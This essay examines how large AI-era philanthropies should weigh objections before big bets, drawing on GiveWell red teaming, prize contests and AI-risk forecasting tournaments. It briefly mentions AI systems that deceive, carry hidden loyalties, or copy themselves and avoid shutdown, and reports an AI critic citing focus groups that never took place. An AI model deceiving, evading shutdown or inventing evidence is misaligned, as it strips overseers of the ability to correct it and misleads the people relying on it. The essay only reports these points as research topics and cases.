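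The critic considered three possible futures for OpenAI. If the company keeps growing steadily, the Foundation's shares will gain more than $1 billion in value each year, so giving $1 billion a year will leave it accumulating wealth instead of distributing it. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, the Foundation will be enormously rich but its money will hardly matter. If the share price collapses, the Foundation may be unable to keep even its existing promise.

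Some readers thought the chance of growth was a reason to wait. One asked whether a charity would prefer $100 now or $10,000 in six years. The critic answered that the Foundation could give generously and still keep most of that growth. If its shares rose a hundredfold in six years, from $150 billion to $15 trillion, they would more than double each year on average. Giving away $20 billion at the end of each year would still leave about $13.3 trillion, only 11% less, and the Foundation would then find that money even harder to spend well.

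The argument for growth is weakest when the money is meant to influence how AI arrives. The shares will probably be worth most in futures where OpenAI has already built very powerful AI and the Foundation can no longer affect how that happens. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the shares rise tenfold because transformative AI has arrived, and a 50% chance that they halve because it hasn't. The Foundation's expected wealth is 5.25 times what it has today. But grants can still influence AI's arrival only in the second case, so the expected money available for that purpose is 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of what the Foundation has today. A programme to cure diseases is less affected, although advanced AI might also make some of that research unnecessary.

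Other readers doubted that a new foundation could give away much more than $1 billion well. Coefficient Giving took more than a decade to reach $1 billion a year. Evidence on how much good most projects do is sparse, and a foundation can't easily hire experts if it doesn't yet know how to recognise them. Large sums also attract fraud and mediocre work. One reader was especially worried about AI safety, where billions of new dollars might make good research harder to find. Another agreed that it would be bad if the Foundation were giving less than 5% of its assets several years from now, but didn't think it had to reach 5% in its first year, and suggested publishing a target, such as 5% by 2028.

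The critic responded that the Foundation didn't have to start from nothing. GiveWell's recommended charities and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, could together absorb at least $2 billion to $3 billion. The Foundation could also hire people with a track record, as it had already done. Taylor's announcement names Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, as head of the Foundation's disease programme. The critic accepted that faster giving would waste more money, but thought losing up to 10% was better than spending years trying to keep losses to 0.1%.

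Both sides have a good case, but for different kinds of grant. Evaluators have studied malaria nets and cash transfers for years, so another year of review would probably change little, and by the arithmetic above even a small loss from delay would outweigh the benefit. The readers' doubts apply much more to grants meant to influence AI. The critic's case is weaker for the Foundation, though, because the grants with the best evidence are not obviously the ones it set out to fund. Its disease programme, for example, starts with AI research on Alzheimer's, shared health data, and new treatments for neglected diseases.

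The Foundation could also sell shares before deciding how to spend the proceeds, which would protect the $25 billion from a crash while its staff examined objections. According to the critic, the Foundation would still control OpenAI after selling, because its power to appoint the company's directors comes with a separate class of shares. Selling would give up some growth and might lower the price of the remaining shares. But a funder can take two years to consider a grant without keeping the money in a single volatile company.

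A slow pace is also not evidence that anyone is examining objections. The gains calculated earlier come from what the funder learns, so a foundation that gives slowly because it has few staff incurs the losses from delay without those gains. In March the Foundation was still looking for an executive director.

### Work that no longer has to wait

Karnofsky himself now sees far more to spend money on. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2025, he listed 39 projects he would like people to take on. They include training AI models to be deceptive so researchers can learn to detect deception, preventing anyone from building hidden loyalties into a model, and training AI systems to do alignment research. He thinks AI safety work used to consist mostly of theorising about alignment and trying to persuade people to care, but that much of it now has a clear goal, and the people doing it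 can tell whether they have succeeded.

He has an interest in this conclusion, because Anthropic does many of these things and his wife's shares give him a large financial stake in the company. But he also thinks that groups outside the AI companies can do just as much good, and anyone can check whether a method for detecting deception works.

A funder can support most of these projects without a long review. A grant to test whether researchers can catch a deceptive model costs little compared with $1 billion, produces results fairly quickly, and leaves the funder free to stop. Cheap safety measures might still speed up the AI race by making products easier to sell, and a model trained to deceive needs secure handling. But the funder can examine these objections in weeks, and would learn more about the effect on the race from making a few grants than from waiting.

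This releases a large but limited amount of money. If each of the 39 projects received as much as Coefficient Giving's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research, the total would be about $1.4 billion. Karnofsky listed only projects he knew of, so there may be room for several times that. Even that would be much less than Ransohoff's estimate of what the new donors could give in a single year.

The list doesn't justify going ahead with bets on which company or country should lead, or on whether AI should arrive sooner or later, because people still disagree about whether racing does more good than harm. Karnofsky argues that careful companies should compete at the frontier, because many of their rivals don't believe in the risks and would carry on if the careful companies dropped out. Critics of Anthropic raise much the same objection to racing that Hoffman raised against OpenAI, and think the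 harm may cancel out much or all of the good Anthropic's research does. A working deception detector wouldn't settle that disagreement, but it would provide some evidence about how hard alignment is, which Karnofsky thought was the question holding up the larger bets in 2022. A funder who delays a bet on company A can therefore meanwhile spend a small part of the money on the listed projects.

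## How can a funder tell that the objections have been well considered?

Funders cannot judge this by how sure they feel, because a lazy search for objections can leave them as confident as a careful one. They need checks that someone outside the organisation could repeat. For each serious objection, an outsider should be able to confirm four things:

- The people who hold the objection accept the funder's statement of it.
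- Somebody competent has argued for it.
- The funder has written down a reply.
- The funder has said in advance what finding would change the decision.

Asking critics to approve the wording of their objection stops a funder from answering a weaker claim. Suppose critics say that a gift to a careful company will make its rivals race harder. A funder who records this as "all AI progress is bad" can reply that AI will help cure diseases, and never address the effect on rivals. The critics don't have to like the reply, but they should agree that it answers their objection.

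Employees who play devil's advocate may know which answer their manager wants, and may not know the best evidence on the other side. Someone who believes an objection will notice when a reply misses the point and will raise the objection again. Competent critics don't need credentials in the field. When GiveWell held a contest for critics of its estimates in 2022, the entrants included health economists, students and people from unrelated fields.

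A written reply lets other people find mistakes in a funder's reasoning. Two of the contest's winners, Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, wanted GiveWell to add a 2021 study to its estimate of how many deaths chlorinated water prevents. GiveWell answered that the study's effect was implausibly large, differed from the other strong evidence and would have changed the combined result a great deal. Because GiveWell gave these reasons in writing, a reader can object that they let its prior beliefs decide which evidence counts.

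Naming in advance the finding that would cancel a campaign prevents the funder from changing the threshold later. For the earlier $1 billion campaign, if the alternative is ordinary grants, the funder should cancel once the chance that the objection is wrong falls below 53%. A review can't help a funder who can't describe any finding that would stop a campaign, because they have already decided.

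A funder can pass all four checks and still give a bad reply to an objection. But the reply will be on record, next to a version of the objection that its supporters recognise, so someone can point out the error before the funder spends the money.

### Objections that nobody has stated

Karnofsky spent years deferring to objections he had never heard. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls encountering the case for AI risk in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He heard it from admirers of Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute, now called MIRI, which warned that a powerful AI system might not share human goals. Karnofsky could follow the basic logic, but he knew of no impressive experts who endorsed MIRI, and many people he spoke to found its ideas silly. He concluded that the experts probably had strong arguments against those ideas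 and weren't bothering to make them.

By 2012 he thought he had found the missing argument, which was that engineers might build advanced AI as a "tool" that gives people answers rather than an "agent" that pursues its own goals. MIRI's supporters couldn't persuade him that agents were more likely, and friends in technical jobs often found the idea of a tool natural.

He began to doubt this explanation after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues took no interest in the risks or feared looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Many of the book's points seemed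 new to people in the field, and Karnofsky saw no researcher use the argument about tools. After a conference in early 2015, he decided he had been wrong to guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments. No academic field had taken responsibility for the question, so nobody clearly qualified as an expert on it.

Funders can't answer an objection that nobody has stated, but if they suspect one exists, they can ask the people most likely to hold it. If those people raise no objection, how much the funders learn depends on whom they asked. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that a strong objection exists, and five experts fail to come up with one. If each expert would independently have found such an objection half the time, the chance that it exists falls to about 4%.

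0.6 × 0.5⁵ ÷ (0.6 × 0.5⁵ + 0.4) = 0.045

If the experts have never thought about the subject, and each would have found the objection only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 54%. The lack of expert support for MIRI before 2014 was therefore weak evidence against it. But by the same reasoning, AI researchers' failure to refute Bostrom's book within a year was weak evidence in its favour, since many of them were new to the ideas.

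Karnofsky concluded that he should investigate strange ideas sooner, and require less proof that other people had ignored them for lack of interest. But he still thought it unwise to bet on ideas just because they "seem logical and have no obvious flaws".

### How much scrutiny a sum deserves

A funder can put a rough ceiling on what a review is worth:

ceiling = sum at stake × chance that the review changes the decision × share of the money's value gained if it does

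If a review has a 5% chance of changing the decision, and changing it would gain half the grant's value, then reviewing a $100,000 grant is worth at most $2,500, or a few days of someone's time. The ceiling is $250,000 for a $10 million grant and $25 million for a $1 billion grant.

In 2023 GiveWell tried red teaming, which means assigning people to look for flaws in a plan. GiveWell's *November 2024 Updates* (2024) describes how a team of its researchers and outside experts spent two weeks on each of its four top charities. Thousands of hours of research already supported GiveWell's recommendations of these charities, but the team found four mistakes and ten other issues that needed work.

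GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that the eight-week exercise led to about $37 million of grants in 2024 that GiveWell would not otherwise have made, and stopped about $20 million that it would have made. Both amounts fall within the range of $5 million to $40 million that GiveWell had predicted. The stopped grants were equal to roughly 6% of that year's total of about $340 million.

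Most of the difference came from a routine check of data sources. GiveWell had relied on a single source for how many people die of each disease. When it compared several, it found that it had badly underestimated malaria in Chad, and it directed more than $29 million there. A more dramatic objection was that GiveWell had underestimated how many people would have bed nets without its campaigns. It had assumed that only 5% to 10% of people would get one, and it now estimates that 25% to 30% of young children would use one. That cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of nets by 20% to 25%, but they were still good enough to fund. A funder who has said in advance which findings would change a decision can tell which objections could change it before spending weeks on them.

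These are GiveWell's estimates of the value of its own exercise, and it works in a field with surveys and trials. A plan to influence who builds transformative AI has had far less research and has no mortality data to correct it, so the chance that a review would change it is probably higher than 5%. In the earlier example, where a $1 billion campaign faces one serious objection and ordinary grants are the alternative, a review that is right 90% of the time adds 1.67 units of good, as much as about $550 million of ordinary grants would. No review costs nearly that much, so a funder with a billion-dollar plan will run out of time and competent critics long before reviews become too expensive.

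Funders need a cheaper form of review for small grants. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes one attempt, in which GiveWell asked AI models to criticise its work in six areas. Each review took about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly spent sifting through 15 or more critiques. About 85% of these were unlikely to matter or misunderstood the research. One model raised a plausible worry that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but the focus groups it cited as evidence never took place.

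The models helped most in areas that GiveWell had studied least, and they rarely raised anything new on bed nets. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of the critiques were relevant, up from 15%. In a reply to *GiveWell's AI red teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, GiveWell staff reported that they had since built a better system that uses several AI agents. A funder choosing between AI companies should be careful with such a system, because one of those companies may have made it.

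### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Some funders have offered money to anyone who could show that they were wrong. GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) told entrants that excellent work might redirect millions of dollars. The contest received 49 entries. Two won $20,000 each, eight won $5,000 each and the other 39 received $500 each, just under $100,000 in total.

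GiveWell also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier critique had inspired the contest. The group had argued that the income gains from treating children for worms fade over time. In *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, the institute calculates that this would cut the total economic benefit by 60%. GiveWell expected its cost-effectiveness estimate to fall by only 10% to 30%, but thought the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. The award was therefore at most 1% of the money it might have helped to redirect.

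A researcher at GiveWell divided the contest entries into 100 suggestions and recorded whether GiveWell planned to work on each one, and how urgently. GiveWell expected the suggestions to move some money between programmes but not to change which charities it recommended. One of the two top prizes went to Noah Haber, who argued that GiveWell was giving too much to uncertain programmes because of the optimizer's curse. GiveWell admitted that people had raised this issue before and that it had never fully addressed it, so even a funder that invites criticism can leave a good objection it already knows about only partly answered.

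The largest prizes came from the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead of the fund announced awards of up to $1.5 million for anyone who changed the fund's beliefs about AI. He thought others had not examined these beliefs enough, and that mistakes could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund published its probabilities, which were Beckstead's own, and how far an entrant would have to move them to win.

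| Claim | Current probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will destroy humanity or its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

This is the clearest statement any of these funders made of what would change its thinking, but the thresholds were coarse. In the earlier comparison of three invented bets, raising the chance of one future by four percentage points was enough to change which bet had the highest expected value. An entrant who moved the fund's probabilities that far would not have won a threshold prize, although the fund also offered smaller awards for informative work.

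Beckstead accepted that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit a mistake. He therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, chosen by the forecasting company Good Judgment, to look for entries that the fund had wrongly passed over. If the panel thought an entry deserved a large prize, its author would get at least $200,000. But the fund kept the final say on its own awards and refused to explain individual decisions, so a losing critic might never have seen a reply.

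The contest ended without a verdict after FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page still lists posts such as Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", which later funders can read for free.

Open Philanthropy (2023) took up the idea with $225,000 in prizes and two similar questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges were employees whose names it kept secret, so that entrants wouldn't write for one person's beliefs. The judges' answers to the second question ranged from about 5% to 50%. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for two thirds of the score, and clarifying a concept counted for the rest.

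*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest drew 135 entries. One of the two $50,000 prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution gives us no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly out of control. The announcement didn't mention whether any judge's estimate had changed. When a reader asked, Schukraft answered that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton".

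That may have been the right reaction, since an essay can contain a good argument for a conclusion the judges had already considered and rejected. Or the judges may have been stubborn. An outsider can't tell which, because the announcement included praise for the winning arguments as a group but no reply to any of them.

In 2026 the funder Macroscopic Ventures paid for a contest about an even broader objection. EA Forum's *CFP* (2026) invited critiques of an argument by the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who thinks our evidence about the long-run effects of our actions is too coarse to compare them. If he is right, nobody can justifiably say whether the expected value of a large bet on AI is positive or negative. Prizes for the best essays were small, but a decisive critique or an original solution could win up to $50,000.

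DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so entrants were unlikely to win by refuting something he had never claimed, but he was also judging whether they had refuted his own claims. The other judges were a philosopher and Macroscopic's grants director. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that none of the 76 essays significantly changed the judges' minds. The judges did not award the $50,000, which is still on offer. Even a winning essay might not have changed any grants, since *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* warns that the bar for influencing Macroscopic's priorities is high.

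Other recent prizes have been for advice on where to send money. The funding platform Manifund offered $500 for essays on how to manage the coming "torrent" of donations. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Dwarkesh asked entrants to recommend a concrete strategy for turning money into results. These questions are useful, but good answers to them will give a funder plans without a list of objections.

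Another weakness of the AI contests is that the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy asked about the future of AI in general, whereas GiveWell asked critics about programmes it was paying for. An entrant could have won a first prize without discussing whether it would be good for country A to lead, or whether a gift to company A would speed up company B. A funder considering one of those bets should publish its plan, including the expected value and the assumptions behind it, and offer a prize for the best case against it.

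### When any one funder can act alone

A plan can go ahead because one funder likes it, even if every other funder has examined it and said no. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. The person who acts will usually be the one with the most optimistic estimate of its value.

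Suppose a campaign to speed up AI in country A would do 1 unit of harm. Five funders estimate its value independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Each funder has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that the campaign does good.

chance that at least one funder pays for it = 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%

None of the five funders has been careless, and on average they correctly think that the campaign is harmful. With ten funders, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 98%. This problem is closely related to the optimizer's curse, except that here many people estimate the value of one plan, instead of one person estimating the value of many. The new AI fortunes make the problem worse because more donors can afford a billion-dollar campaign by themselves.

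The funders could agree to act only if most of them approve. In the example, that would cut the chance that the harmful campaign goes ahead from 84% to 17%. Requiring all five to approve would almost eliminate that chance, but would also block most good ideas. If the campaign would really do 1 unit of good, all five would approve it only 16% of the time, while a majority would approve it 83% of the time.

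Donors who compete or barely know each other are unlikely to hold a formal vote, but a funder about to act alone can still ask the others why they declined. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend giving weight to the group's judgement. This resembles the deference that Karnofsky regretted, since he too had taken other people's lack of support as a sign that something was wrong. But other funders' lack of support is evidence against a plan only if they have considered it. If four funders studied a plan and turned it down, a fifth has good evidence against it, and the four can probably state their objections.

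### Would this much scrutiny kill unusual bets?

Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving, which Berger likened to venture capital, sometimes means backing ideas that contradict conventional wisdom and some experts, and have little clear evidence behind them. A committee that demanded an answer to every doubt might reject all such ideas. Staff who must defend each decision in public might also prefer plans that are easy to defend.

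Karnofsky found some historical support for this worry. When he studied large foundations, he was surprised by how many of their impressive successes had depended on the funder sticking to a vision, with little of the trial and error he had thought essential. He also gave key individuals a lot of power over Open Philanthropy's grants because he believed bold giving depends on personal judgement. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich argued that a foundation that insists on proof of results within a year gives up the long-term experiments it is best placed to run.

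The four checks don't require proof, consensus or quick results. A funder can write "most experts disagree with us, here is their argument, and here is why we think it fails" and then make the grant. Berger said his staff examine possible hits in a "more journalistic way", without asking whether every project delivered exactly what it promised. A written exchange with critics would fit that approach well.

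Writing everything down is difficult. Open Philanthropy tried to be unusually open about its reasoning and found this so hard that it no longer finds it mysterious that other foundations are secretive. The difficulty is a good reason to exempt most hits-based bets from the full procedure, but not a campaign to help one country lead, because its success might itself do harm. A portfolio of bets like that can include enormous failures as well as enormous successes.

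### Reviewers who share the funder's views or need its money

People who share a worldview tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose two reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's judgement half the time and judges independently otherwise, this rises to 12%.

Karnofsky's change of mind made this problem harder to avoid. No established field studied AI risk, so he came to see effective altruists as the people most likely to have useful expertise on such unusual questions, and his organisation began paying to expand their community. That was reasonable, but it meant that many of the best-informed reviewers held similar views and depended on the same donor.

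The dependence extends to successful critics. Alongside the 2023 contest, Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. According to a footnote, Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute two months after the tournament ended. The grants may well have rewarded good work, but they also give the institute much more to lose if it challenges Open Philanthropy's views again.

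Journalists who might report on these disputes are in a similar position. Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving, and so does the publisher of Transformer, which ran *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Both disclose this, and Asterisk gave one of philanthropy's best-known critics as much space as Coefficient's chief executive. Disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias in what they read, but it can't show them criticism that an editor or researcher withheld because they were worried about losing funding.

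Shares in AI companies create another conflict. While the Future Fund was inviting people to prove that AI risk was "a misguided sideshow", FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had at least $500 million invested in Anthropic, according to The Seattle Times' *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto empire has disrupted AI*. Anthropic's new fund will be a company that it wholly owns. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that, unlike a foundation, the fund won't have to publish tax returns or pay out a minimum each year. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities, but outsiders will depend on what it chooses to include.

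Funders can reduce these problems without finding perfectly neutral reviewers. They can let someone else choose the critics, and pay those critics in advance so that the fee doesn't depend on the verdict. They can also let an outside panel award money against the funder's wishes, as the Future Fund planned. The superforecasters on its panel had good records only on shorter-term questions, so they weren't experts on AI in 2070, but they had no previous grants to defend. When the bet is on a particular AI company, anyone who holds shares in that company or a rival should stay out of the final decision. A foundation whose whole endowment is such stock can't fully meet that condition, so publishing its reply to the objections is even more important.

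### People who have no say

A funder could examine every objection honestly and still lack the right to go ahead. Reich calls large-scale philanthropy the use of private assets for public influence, and thinks a democracy should respond to it with scrutiny, not gratitude. He gave the example of Bill Gates watching a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try it in America. Reich said he also has ideas about schools when he exercises, but doesn't have the money to impose them.

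He would keep large foundations and have them pay for long experiments that governments and companies neglect. They would then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt the experiments that work. He thinks the danger grows when donors try to change public policy directly.

Berger sees a billionaire's gift as an extension of ordinary giving, with people using their own money to pursue their own idea of a good world. He thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves too little room for individual freedom. He also points out that democratic approval can leave out the people who matter most. Children who need a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections, and people who would move into new housing can't vote in a city where they don't live yet. Reich replies that freedom of expression doesn't entitle donors to tax breaks and permanent foundations, though he concedes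 that his theory is hard to apply to giving across borders.

Berger's defence works best for gifts that people can refuse. A family that doesn't trust a vaccine can usually turn it down, but nobody can opt out of a world in which country A leads in AI. Bets of that kind are much closer to Reich's example of a donor reshaping a public institution, except that they affect everyone's future. Reich's remedy is also incomplete, because country A's legislature might approve a plan to help country A win, and people in country B would still have no say.

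Karnofsky's standard offers only partial help, because it requires the funder to have good reasons but not anyone's permission. But objections from the people affected still count, and a funder who has never asked for them has not searched competently. Before backing country A, the funder could pay respected critics in country B to explain what they fear, check the wording with them, and publish an answer. Country B would not get a vote, but the funder might learn, for example, that country B's government would treat the gift as a hostile act and speed up its own programme, which could turn a good bet into a bad one.

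## What should a funder do when careful discussion does not settle the matter?

A funder can answer every known objection in writing and still find that well-informed people disagree about whether the bet is good. Karnofsky's standard permits the bet if the funder's estimate accounts for the unsettled objection and is still positive, but not if the funder can't tell whether the bet would do more good than harm. Disputes about AI can easily leave a funder in either situation, because even long, well-organised arguments have changed few minds.

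### Months of argument, little agreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent four months estimating threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that encouraged participants to persuade as well as to be right, by favouring explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants competed in teams for money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

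The median AI expert ended up putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's view. They would find this puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially, but it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

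The disagreement may also have persisted for more ordinary reasons. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants said that they were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor place to argue about something so complicated.

The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people who each spent more time on the question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical about AI risk, and the other eleven were concerned about it. The search for the concerned group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The institute paid participants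 by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Over eight weeks, they wrote to each other on a forum and held regular one-on-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
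| Chance that AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% overstates how persuasive the discussion was. Six members lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

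Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The sceptics also expected powerful AI to arrive. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop goals that threaten them, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

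The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who share the same starting beliefs, and know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom et al.) notes that people rarely share the same starting beliefs in practice. The two groups here clearly didn't, so even flawless reasoning might not have led them to agree.

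Participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The change is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it above 1%, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. A few more years of evidence probably won't settle this dispute for a funder.

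The study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common such stubborn disputes are. Adversarial collaborations in other research have gone somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who took part in one described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

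### How the forecasts have fared

The estimates from 2022 and 2023 are not reliable as current odds. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the example of AI systems reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

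The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy, where both were too optimistic. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views on existential risk. A funder therefore can't use the scores to decide which side to believe about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes so slowly.

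The institute's newer panel of experts has also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, that was only five problems out of 15, so the jump is less dramatic than it sounds.

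The next example is harder to explain away. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

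Evidence has moved people on some questions. Over nine months, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and the two groups now nearly agree. So a funder should distrust forecasts of slow progress in what AI can do, but agreement about AI's importance doesn't show whether company A or company B should build it first.

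Even if experts agreed completely, a lot would remain unknown. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The rest is each expert's own uncertainty.

### Can anyone know the sign of such a bet?

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than forecasters refusing to change their minds. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves begins with small acts, such as helping someone across a road. The delay may change who meets whom and which children are born, with enormous consequences over the centuries. Greaves thinks people can ignore these unforeseeable consequences, because they have no more reason to expect good ones from helping than from walking past. She calls this simple cluelessness.

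Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when a person has some reasons to think that an act's indirect effects would be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. A gift to a careful AI company is an example. The company might use its lead to make AI safe, or its rivals might race harder and cut corners on safety. The funder can't assume that these effects cancel out just because it doesn't know which is larger.

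A funder can represent such ignorance by using a range of credences instead of a single one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die. If one face has a star, two don't and the other three are hidden, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from this kind of ignorance rather than randomness.

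For the earlier $1 billion campaign, with its possible gain of 10 units or loss of 5, let *q* be the chance that the objection is wrong. Then

expected value = 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5

If the evidence supports any *q* from 20% to 80%, the campaign could be worth anywhere from −2 to 7 units, so the funder can't say that it looks good.

In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Andreas Mogensen used a rule called maximality, which permits any option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every credence in the range. The campaign is better than doing nothing when *q* is 80% and worse when *q* is 20%, so the funder may choose either. (Unanimous approval, the stricter rule discussed earlier, would support neither.) Mogensen argued that we know so little about the distant future that maximality doesn't even require a donor to prefer malaria nets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which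 grants wishes to seriously ill children. If the rule can't rank those two, it is unlikely to rank two ways of influencing AI. A funder could still make its bet, but it couldn't claim that the best analysis favoured that bet.

Anthony DiGiovanni, whose argument was the subject of the Macroscopic Ventures contest, added a further problem in a 2025 series on what he calls unawareness. Even a wide range of credences covers only the possibilities that someone has thought of. Some outcomes have occurred to nobody. Others exist only in outline, since "company A leads" describes countless different worlds, and how good they are depends on details no one has imagined. A simplified version of the problem is

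value of the bet = (1 − *u*) × value if the future is one we have imagined + *u* × value if it is not

where *u* is the chance of a future nobody has imagined. If *u* is 10% and the campaign is worth 5.5 units in the imagined futures, they contribute 4.95. If its value in the others could be anywhere from −100 to 100, the total could be anywhere from about −5 to 15. It is tempting to assume that good and bad surprises balance and write zero. DiGiovanni thinks nobody has grounds for claiming an exact balance, any more than for claiming a particular imbalance.

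DiGiovanni's argument is awkward for Karnofsky because limiting the test to "extant" objections doesn't answer it. A plan can still pass the negative test if nobody has stated the objection that would defeat it, but the positive test requires a verdict that DiGiovanni doubts any reasoning could justify.

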